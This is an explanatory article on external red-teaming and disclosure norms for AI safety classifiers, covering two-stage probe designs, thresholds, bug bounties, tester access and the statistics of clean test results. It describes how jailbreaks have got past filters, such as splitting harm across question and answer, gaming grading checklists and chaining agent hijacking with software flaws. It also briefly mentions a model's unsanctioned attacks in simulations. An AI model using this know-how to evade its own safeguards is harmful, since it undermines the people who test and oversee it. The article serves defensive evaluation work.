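# External red-teaming and disclosure norms for AI safety classifiers and content filters before deployment

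## What a safety classifier is and why outsiders attack it before release

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. This training holds up poorly against people who try to defeat it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by its training, blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. When Anthropic added a system to check the model's inputs and outputs, more than 95% of the attacks failed.

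These checking systems are called content filters, and the simplest are just rules, such as a list of banned words. A safety classifier is a more capable filter. It is a model, either separate from the main model or attached to it, that scores inputs or outputs for prohibited content. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models that customers use through a programming interface (an API) come with some sort of filter.

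Much now depends on these systems. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, with strong ones, went to everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the safeguards keep the public version from giving attackers special help. People outside the company would like to check that claim, and the main way to do so is external red-teaming, in which people who do not work for the developer attack the system with the developer's agreement.

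### One request through a two-stage design

A classifier reads text, computes a score and compares it with a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule for Google DeepMind's classifiers as a function that outputs 1 if the score is above a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A 1 triggers whatever response the developer has chosen.

Classifiers differ in which text they read. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, and an output classifier reads the model's answer. Anthropic's first generation, in 2025, had one of each. Attackers then found ways to get answers that looked harmless on their own and were recognizably harmful only when read with the question. An exchange classifier reads the two together. It scores the prompt first and keeps scoring as the model writes, so it can stop an answer partway through. Cunningham, Wei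 and colleagues, all at Anthropic, report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the change cut the rate of serious breaches per attempt by more than half. It also made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run, and Anthropic developed a two-stage design, published in January 2026, to reduce that cost.

Suppose a chemistry student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 why some pesticides are poisonous to people. As the model processes the question and writes its answer, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe multiplies these activations by learned weights and sums the results to score each token. A running average smooths the scores so that one odd word does not trigger a flag. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham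 and colleagues estimate that the probe needs roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Anthropic can therefore run the probe on everything.

If the probe's score stays under its threshold, the student gets the answer and no other classifier looks at it. If the talk of poisons pushes the score over, the exchange goes to a second stage. There a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, reads the exchange for itself, and the system combines the two opinions:

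final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Only this combined score can lead to a refusal. Anthropic ran the system for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries, so the second stage would have cleared more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, but the user never notices it. This matters because the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did.

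The second stage still uses the probe's score because the probe makes different mistakes from the separate classifier. Their scores on attack attempts agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did, and a second score is more useful when it is independent of the first. Anthropic also argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final output. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as full language models do, at a tiny fraction of the computing cost, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Another concern with the two-stage design is that the stronger classifier never runs on an attack that the probe fails to flag.

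The 0.05% refusal rate needs some care because Anthropic's announcement and technical paper compare it with different figures. The announcement calls it an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper gives the previous generation a refusal rate of 0.073% on production traffic, and gives two intermediate designs 0.038% and 0.036%, both lower than the final design's rate. The reduction in computing overhead, to 3.5% of the previous generation's, looks much more solid. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

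Other companies divide the work differently. Google DeepMind's cascade uses a probe with two thresholds. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and only the requests in between go to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first tier as a fast topic classifier that checks whether the content relates to biology at all, leaving the harder judgement to a second tier.

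### Pass, block or fallback

A request goes through if no classifier flags it. If one does, the system may block the request, so that the user gets a refusal or sees the answer break off, or it may fall back to a weaker model that answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 at launch handed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones. With a fallback, a mistaken flag does less harm because the user still gets an answer, so the developer can flag more requests. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported an early figure from Anthropic that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without any fallback. Up to 5% of sessions could therefore have included one, a much higher rate than the 0.05%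 of queries above, even allowing for the difference between a session and a query.

One model can have several classifiers with different consequences. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models, sets them out. On Opus 5.5, a request for a working software exploit falls back to Opus 4.8 and a dual-use question in virology falls back to Opus 5, while an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning gets a plain block. The classifiers check everything the model reads, files and search results included, so text that the user never typed can set them off. In Anthropic's own apps a notice tells the user about the switch. Customers on the API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do they get a stopped response with a reason attached. Two testers of the same model may therefore see different behaviour depending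 on the door they came in by. (The notice matters to testers too: some safeguards weaken or change an answer without telling the user, which makes them silent interventions.)

### The threshold and the safety margin

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. The increase in blocked harmless requests is usually much larger, because nearly all users are harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, or about 500 requests. At a lower threshold, it catches 95 and wrongly flags 0.5%, or about 5,000. The lower threshold therefore stops 15 more dangerous requests and blocks about 4,500 more harmless ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the 15 requests could have led to, which statistics about the classifier don't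 measure.

Google DeepMind's researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false alarms over harmless questions that resemble attacks. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed about 9% of short, undisguised attacks, but it missed 42% of attacks that another AI model had disguised. Another probe they compared missed only 4% of the disguised attacks, but it flagged 44% of very long ordinary prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security, which would make it useless in a product.

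A claim that a classifier withstood attack means little without its false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything is perfectly robust. Anthropic's first prototype survived an estimated 3,000 hours of attack by outsiders in a bug bounty (a programme that pays for each valid finding), but Anthropic says it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Outsiders mostly cannot plot the whole trade-off between robustness and false positives themselves because, as François and colleagues note, commercial APIs such as GPT-4's do not provide the underlying probability scores.

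Developers sometimes deliberately set a classifier to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, called a safety margin, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any of its earlier models. The margin guards against ordinary classifier mistakes and some attacks, because a user who tricks the classifier a little may only get an answer to a harmless request within the margin.

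When a classifier blocks too much, legitimate users suffer. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and biologists could hardly use it. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Rather than only adjusting the threshold, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define prohibited content, generated new training data from them and retrained the classifier. A better classifier can in principle reduce both kinds of error at once, whereas moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but an outside test would help measure how much more harm the classifier misses because it is more permissive.

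### Jailbreaks, and why the universal ones matter most

A jailbreak, called a "bypass" in some sources, is a prompting method that gets past a system's safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by scope. A minor one gets into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one works on most requests in a prohibited domain.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Building a weapon or carrying out a serious intrusion takes many steps, and somebody with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one step and is stuck at the next. A universal jailbreak is more likely to help with all of them. Finding one may take weeks, but the attacker can then reuse it for each new question with little effort and pass it on to people who could never have found it.

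"Most requests" doesn't specify a cut-off, which varies between tests. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of target queries in a domain. Their headline result is that nobody found one against the final system, but there they count only attacks that answered all eight target questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One attack in that test got answers to more than five of the eight, which seems to meet the paper's definition of a universal jailbreak but narrowly misses the stricter standard.

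People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone shortly after it came out, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

### Why the developer's own tests are not enough

Developers do attack their own classifiers, but people who design a defence tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. The best evidence for this predates today's chatbots. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, and broke all of them. The designers had tried attacks adapted to their own defences but had still missed the weaknesses that outsiders found.

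A good score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence will handle new ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers tested eight defences against three kinds of attack on Gemini 2.0. In 16 of the 24 pairings, attacks adapted to the defence did at least as well as fixed ones, though the fixed attacks sometimes did better.

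Outside testers have also found flaws in safety classifiers. Anthropic gave early versions of its classifiers to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that they found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led the company to restructure its whole safeguard architecture rather than patch a single flaw. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that UK AISI's work with the company produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Both accounts come from companies that were pleased with the partnerships, but a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product.

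A single group of outsiders may not be enough either. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme failed to find a universal jailbreak in an earlier two-stage system, but experts outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Testing before release mainly helps developers find flaws before attackers do. A flaw that a tester finds in a prototype harms nobody, and the developer can still change the design. After release, anyone who finds the same flaw can exploit it until it is fixed, and the fix may make the product worse for users. When Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier in June 2026 to close a reported bypass, the new version flagged more harmless coding requests. However, the results of testing before release can become outdated. Fable 5's classifiers changed at least twice in the two months after launch, so testers' findings from the spring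 no longer fully matched the system in use. OpenAI concluded that continuing work with outside testers yields more than a one-off evaluation before launch.

### Two separate questions about disclosure

Design disclosure means publishing how a classifier works and what it is meant to block. The developer decides whether to do this and can take its time, but the decision is difficult because the same details help both honest testers and attackers. Anthropic has published the two-stage architecture of Fable 5's classifiers and a detailed list of the cybersecurity requests they should and should not stop. It said it gave other material, such as documented vulnerabilities and the specific prohibited requests, to trusted government testers.

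Findings disclosure means telling the developer, other parties or the public about a jailbreak that somebody has discovered. An outsider usually starts the process, and it is urgent because the jailbreak still works while people decide whom to tell. Anthropic takes reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes.

The two questions call for different rules, but the answer to the first affects the second. An outsider who gets Fable 5 to find a software flaw needs the published list, as well as the model's answer, to tell whether the safeguards have failed. According to the list, Anthropic intends to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. It regards finding easier flaws as low-risk, although its classifiers often block that too.

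## How an external test is set up

Most external tests of a classifier follow the same steps. The developer decides what the system has to stop, picks testers, gives them some access and lets them attack it for a limited time. When a tester claims a jailbreak, somebody checks it, the developer fixes the fault and the testers try again. At the end somebody writes a report, which may or may not be made public. Much of a test's value depends on choices the developer makes before the attacks begin.

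### Fixing the target and choosing the testers

A usage policy is a poor target for a test because it sets rules for users but no standard for the safeguards. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) advises developers to restate each rule as a requirement for the safeguards, so if the policy bans using the model for cyberattacks, the safeguards must prevent that use. Developers should also state which attackers they have in mind, since an amateur with little time and a funded team with months to work call for different tests. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that red-teaming research has often had the wrong priorities and should put testing against clear product specifications before testing for abstract social biases or ethical principles.

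In practice, testers are often required to get answers to a short list of questions. For its bounty on GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) set ten questions on biology and chemistry and asked for a single prompt that would get all ten answered without triggering moderation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) set five. Anthropic sends accepted testers a set of harmful biology questions and, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), grades the answers by how detailed and accurate they are. A fixed list makes it easier to agree on whether an attack succeeded. But the list covers a small part of what the classifier is supposed to block, and outsiders who haven't seen the questions can't judge how hard they are.

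Developers vet the testers because the questions are sensitive and a successful attack produces dangerous text. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and also invites people from its list of trusted biology red-teamers. Anthropic reviews applications and sends invitations through HackerOne. Both companies require a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic (2025) said it made its bounty on unreleased classifiers invite-only so that its staff could answer submissions promptly.

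Vetting may also keep out good attackers. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public contests in which people try to break AI models for prize money. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Screening applicants for biosecurity experience could easily have excluded that person. Fredrikson also thinks the pool of capable and willing testers has shrunk, because attacking an AI agent that browses the web takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

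### The attack period

Testers often get little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers usually have to rely on tools they already have. They can't design new methods or rerun tests that failed, so they mostly find the obvious weaknesses. But during a longer test, the developer may change the model so much that the testers' version no longer matches the one it releases.

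Bounties can run much longer because they don't have to delay a launch. According to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, testers had from 28 April to 27 July to attack GPT-5.5. Many of these programmes, however, test systems that are already deployed. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and opened its biology bounty to testers on 16 September. Anthropic's current bounty mainly covers the classifiers already running on its most advanced model, although the company sometimes adds a targeted programme for classifiers it hopes to launch.

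How closely the developer and testers work together also matters. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI says the teams met about once a week and that it built custom configurations in response to the testers' findings. Anthropic reports daily contact with its government testers during critical phases.

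### Reproducing, repairing and retesting

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single successful attack may be luck. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* reports that OpenAI's public safety bounty requires a hijacking of an AI agent to work at least half the time. (The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI sends to its private campaigns.) A jailbroken model may also produce confident nonsense. Anthropic therefore gave government testers "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual training to refuse. Testers can compare a jailbroken answer with the unprotected model's answer to judge how much of the dangerous content got out.

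The fix depends on where the fault is. OpenAI responded to some of UK AISI's reports by changing the product's engineering, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. It then let UK AISI attack the strengthened version, and the two repeated the cycle. A retest needs new attacks as well as the original one, because the developer may only have taught the classifier to recognise the original's wording.

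As a last step, UK AISI recommends that the developer explain why its evidence meets the original requirement, show that argument to outsiders for criticism, and publish it, with redactions if necessary. It also recommends planning regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.

### Bounties, contests and government teams

The steps are similar everywhere, but testers work on very different terms. A bounty pays them for success. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in May 2025 and up to $35,000 by March 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology campaign into an ongoing private programme and doubled its reward to $50,000. Anthropic pays for each novel universal jailbreak, while OpenAI's campaigns on GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 promised the full sum only to the first person to find one, with smaller awards at the company's discretion. Testers who suspect that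 somebody else is ahead have less reason to keep going under OpenAI's rule.

Gray Swan runs red-teaming contests as an intermediary between developers and testers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for the contest that began in October 2026. That contest tests whether instructions hidden in web pages can hijack an agent. It doesn't test a filter on dangerous knowledge, but the same arrangement would work for one. The public contests use models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes with unprotected models, and it vets the participants in these and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

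Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* introduces a looser arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Through it, the company gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs, with no required results, and is building a network of specialists who will take part in red-teaming directly. The gifts may be small. A group at New York University received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), the same amount that OpenAI offered for one jailbreak of GPT-5. The gifts pay for safety research in general, so a lab could accept one without ever attacking a Microsoft product.

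Government institutes have their own staff and budgets. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda with the American institute now called CAISI. Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reported that these gave the institute access to new models before and after release. UK AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026 that includes safeguard testing. In June 2026, after a dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised further support for testing models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It said it would give designated government partners early access to these models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside the evaluators, and provide computing power for their tests.

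| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the testers | How long they have | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | Anthropic | Anthropic, from applications | Open-ended since 2025 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's biology bounties | OpenAI | OpenAI, by invitation and application | Three months for GPT-5.5, now open-ended | OpenAI, through a non-disclosure agreement |
| Gray Swan's contests, as described by Kahn | Developers, as sponsors or clients | Open entry in public contests, vetting in private ones | Weeks, for the contest of October 2026 | Non-disclosure agreements in private contests |
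| Microsoft's EXTRA | Microsoft | Microsoft | No fixed period announced | The labs for gift-funded research; no terms announced for direct red-teaming |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Governments, with access and staff time from developers | The institutes | From under a week to several months | Shared in practice, with some reports by the institutes and some by the developers |

### What the testers may see

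A tester who sees only what an ordinary user sees has to guess what each safeguard did. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read outputs, and may also be able to switch the classifiers off. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the classifier's response to each prompt. With white-box access, testers can inspect the classifier itself and run it separately from the main model.

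Information about the safeguards is a separate matter, and here the paper proposes three levels of disclosure to evaluators.

At the minimal level, the developer gives testers a list of its safety mechanisms, such as input filters, output filters and training to refuse, along with the kinds of incident it tracks and known vulnerabilities. Testers can see which approaches the developer has taken and notice if one is missing. Charnock and colleagues think such a list gives an attacker little help. That seems right for the mechanisms, but a description of an unrepaired vulnerability would help any attacker.

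The substantial level adds measured error rates, the thresholds at which a safeguard intervenes and the architecture of the filters. Suppose a developer discloses that its classifier catches 98% of test requests about chemical weapons and 85% of those about biological ones. Testers with only a week would start with biological weapons. If they also know that a first stage that uses little compute decides whether a stronger classifier runs, as in Anthropic's two-stage design, they can check what the first stage misses. An attacker could use the same information if it leaked.

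At the comprehensive level, testers get the classifier's weights (the learned numbers that determine its scores) and its training data, including collections of adversarial prompts. They can then run the classifier as often as they like and look for subjects that the training data covers poorly. This material is also the most dangerous to leak, because an attacker could use it to practice attacks without sending the developer any suspicious requests. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping it in a controlled environment, with accounts that expire, access only to what each tester needs, and a log of everything the testers open. They also warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's secrets to another.

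The levels overlap a little, because Charnock and colleagues include filter thresholds in their descriptions of both the substantial and the comprehensive level. They also combine model access, information and time into three broader packages. Even the most basic package includes the filters' architecture and performance figures, so they evidently don't think a list of mechanisms alone is enough for a serious evaluation.

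In 2025, Anthropic gave government testers details of its safeguard architecture and live classifier scores, in addition to its documented vulnerabilities and prohibited requests. The same year, OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy on biological misuse and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. Both companies say this made the testers more effective. Live scores, for example, let a tester see which changes are working even when every attempt is refused. However, a jailbreak found with this help may be one that an ordinary attacker would never find. OpenAI makes this point about some of UK AISI's findings, and it is a fair one, though it also serves OpenAI's interests.

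### One layer at a time, and then all of them

When a protected model refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model's training or from a classifier. If the model refuses first, the tester can't tell whether the output classifier would have caught a harmful answer. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that UK AISI could test the others. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept interrupting the tests.

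Testing the classifier separately gives the tester more successful attacks to study. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal training and the classifier each miss 10 attacks in 100, and that their misses are independent. The whole system then misses about 1 in 100. In 100 attempts, a tester can expect one success against the whole system but ten against the classifier alone, perhaps enough to see what the successful attacks have in common. The classifier's weakness matters even while refusal training stops most of the attacks the classifier misses, because the developer may later retrain the main model to refuse less.

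UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so it proposes testing the components separately and combining the results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. The developer can then put that estimate into a model of how many attackers would give up.

Combining the layers' separate miss rates can give a misleading estimate. The figure of 1 in 100 in the example above depends on the two layers making unrelated mistakes. If the same ten attacks fool both layers, the whole system misses 10 in 100, ten times the estimate. Testers can find out whether the mistakes overlap only by attacking the complete system.

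Other weaknesses exist only in the connections between the parts. UK AISI found configurations of OpenAI's products in which malicious content could get in or out without triggering moderation, so even a perfect classifier would not have helped. CAISI found a similar problem when it tested the security, rather than the content filters, of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. It discovered two ordinary software vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless because other protections blocked them. When it combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, the whole chain worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the fault within one business day.

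Testing the parts of a system can also make the whole look weaker than it is. By the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak against the full system triggered a large number of moderation flags. The testers could continue because bans were disabled, but a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

A developer can offer one model with different safeguards to different customers, so testing "the whole system" may mean testing several systems. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major configuration. It also criticises current evaluations for concentrating on model-level safeguards and neglecting access controls and monitoring after release.

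### When the developer picks its own examiners

A company could get a flattering result from an external test without anyone lying. Under the terms of its bounty, Anthropic writes the questions, selects the testers, judges the submissions at its sole discretion and pays the rewards. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they took part, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose a jailbreak, even one already fixed. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

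A developer probably influences an external test less by paying the testers than by choosing what they attack and what they may reveal. Bounty hunters earn nothing if they find no flaws, so payment encourages them to find some. A contracted company has more of a conflict of interest, because it gets its fee whatever it finds and would like to be hired again. Gray Swan, for example, works for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that it goes easy on them, but an outsider can't easily check whether it does.

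One way to make a test more independent is to use government testers, whose salaries don't come from the developer. UK AISI's red team has published findings on its website that developers would not have chosen to advertise, including an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems (February 2026) and a report on unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations (September 2026). But developers cooperate voluntarily, so one that disliked the results could offer less access next time.

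Governments also have their own interests. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's task as collaborating with leading American developers to protect the private sector. The statement lists no vulnerabilities and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. The public therefore learned about those flaws in September 2025 mostly from the companies whose products had them. The June 2026 announcement that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong also came from the developer, Anthropic.

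Another option is to embed evaluators from an outside organisation in the company for months. They could see tests that the developer ran but chose not to report. Charnock and colleagues argue that sustained access makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs, and note that other industries already manage the security risks with on-site document rooms, escorts and temporary accounts. Someone still has to choose the evaluators, and they might come to see things the company's way after a year in the same office.

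Fixed publication rights would cost less than a government team or an embedded evaluator. Before the test begins, the testers and the developer would agree that the testers may publish the outcome, whatever it is, after a set period, and that the developer may remove only details that would help an attacker. Safety can justify keeping methods secret, even after a jailbreak is repaired, because a variant may still work. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from learning that twenty testers spent a month on a classifier and two of them broke it. Without a right to publish at least that much, even a government team or an embedded evaluator may be able to inform only the developer, and everyone else has to take the developer's word for what they found.

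## How test results are scored and what a clean result proves

A developer may report how many testers took part, how many hours they spent, and that they found no universal jailbreak. To interpret that result, readers also need to know what the testers counted as a success and how easily they could have missed a jailbreak that exists.

### What the scores count

The simplest score is the share of attacks that succeed, and it depends heavily on which attacks are in the sample. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of the machine-written attacks got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own training. When Anthropic's researchers replayed a sample of prompts from human testers against a slightly older version of the model, about 14% succeeded. The gap came largely from differences between the two sets of prompts. The researchers had removed from the machine-written set every prompt that failed against a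 model with no refusal training. Only about 16% of the human prompts worked even against such a model, probably because the testers had watered down their questions to get them past the classifiers.

An average also treats all attacks alike, although a real attacker will use the best one available. A 0.5% success rate over 10,000 attempts could mean fifty unrelated flukes or one universal jailbreak that worked fifty times. An average can also hide blocks that come too late. In a check of 10,000 answers, Anthropic's system eventually blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the user would have seen harmful text before the output classifier stopped the answer.

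A bounty score usually depends on how many target questions the tester got answered and in how much detail. To measure detail, Anthropic has an unprotected model answer each question and uses the answers to build a checklist of key facts. A tester's answer passes if it scores at least half of what the unprotected model scores on average. The results depend heavily on this pass mark. Of the 113 reports in Anthropic's first bounty, nine answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail, but none answered more than five at full detail. The results also depend on which questions are chosen, since more than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest.

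Testers can game a checklist. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grading, for example with answers that matched many items simply because they were long. This made the classifiers look weaker than they were. Anthropic also told testers which answers had passed, whereas a real novice could not easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, and the resulting wrong answers are an obstacle for an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard multiple-choice science questions. It normally got 74% right, but under two jailbreaks it got 49% and 32%, where guessing would have got about 25%. The number of questions a jailbreak unlocks is therefore a poor measure of its value unless the graders also check whether the answers are right.

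A third measure is the rate at which testers find serious flaws, per hour or per thousand queries, which allows comparisons between tests of different lengths. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious breach if it answers more than five of eight questions at half detail. Testers found 13 such breaches of the older design in 695,000 queries and one breach of the final design in 198,000. The rate fell by 73%, but the final design's rate is based on a single breach. If the two designs were equally easy to break, the newer one would still have had at most one of the 14 breaches about 15% of the time. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the tests, which could have raised or lowered the rate.

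Finally, testers can report how much time or money they needed to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI has found one in every system it has tested, so it compares systems by how long experts take to find one. For biological misuse, that time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

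The time it takes to find a jailbreak applies only to the kind of request tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Xander Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Search time also doesn't reflect how easily other people can reuse the jailbreak, and averages usually leave out the testers who gave up. Similarly, an unclaimed $35,000 bounty doesn't show that a jailbreak costs more than $35,000, because somebody who has one may prefer to keep it or may dislike the terms.

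### What finding nothing rules out

When testers find no universal jailbreak, there is no search time to report, but the length of the test still sets a limit on how easy one can be to find. Suppose finds arrive independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of finding nothing in T hours is then e^(−λT). That falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a clean test gives a 95% upper bound of:

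λ ≈ 3 / T finds per hour

After 1,000 hours of testing without a find, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 0.003 finds an hour, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, a 1,000-hour test would still produce no finds 5% of the time, rising to 37% if the true rate were one find every 1,000 hours.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours on the 2025 prototype, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The bound is therefore between one universal jailbreak every 1,080 hours and one every 2,470. Even this may be too favourable, because the estimate relies partly on testers' self-reported hours, which the researchers warn may be too high. The final system of 2026 had an estimated 1,736 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, and its bound of one every 579 hours is weaker only because people spent less time attacking it.

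The upper bound also depends on which failures are counted. One report on the 2025 prototype seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a bug that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it. The researchers excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed. Counting the report as one find raises the upper bound to about 4.7/T, more than 50% higher than with no finds.

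These bounds are weak given how much attention a popular model gets. Suppose people spend 100,000 hours attacking it after release. At a rate of 0.003 an hour, they would find 300 universal jailbreaks. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number over those 100,000 hours is below 0.1, the developer would need three million clean hours of testing, or about 1,500 people working full time for a year. No affordable test can show by itself that a released classifier will stay unbroken.

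### When attackers differ from testers

Even the weak bound holds only if the attackers resemble the testers. Suppose one person in 200 can break a classifier in about 20 hours and nobody else can break it. A test with 100 people drawn at random has a 61% chance of including none of these experts, and without them it will come up clean however long it lasts. The calculated bound would keep falling as the hours added up, even though an expert could still break the system in 20 hours. Something like this probably happened with Anthropic's earlier two-stage system, where bounty participants failed to break the system and outside experts later succeeded.

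Hours from different testers aren't interchangeable. If a flaw takes one person 30 hours of continuous work to find, 100 testers who each stop after ten hours will miss it, despite working 1,000 hours in total. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty averaged about 26 hours each. In a later test of a system with the same basic design, the four jailbreaks that got every question answered took an average of 27 hours. Some participants in the first bounty must have worked much longer than average, but many probably stopped before they had a realistic chance of finding such a jailbreak.

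Attackers may also be better equipped than the testers were, because they can use tools that didn't exist at the time of the test and, once a model is public, copy or buy other people's jailbreaks. The system itself may change too. Anthropic's case for the stricter protections it introduced in May 2025 relied partly on large-scale red-teaming of earlier versions of its classifiers, along with more recent tests of the versions it was preparing to release. Hours spent testing an earlier version provide some evidence about its successor, but they shouldn't be added to the successor's T.

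Testers sometimes have advantages over real attackers. They get feedback on their attempts and often have protection from account bans, so an ordinary criminal might do much worse. A clean result from strong testers is therefore good evidence that most individuals working alone would fail, but much weaker evidence that nobody will succeed.

### What the refusal rates measure

A robustness figure and the false positive rate reported with it should come from the same system. In Anthropic's 2025 work, they came from different ones. The prototype that withstood the bug bounty refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The often-quoted 0.38% comes from a later version that blocked only content about chemical weapons and that the researchers tested only with automated attacks.

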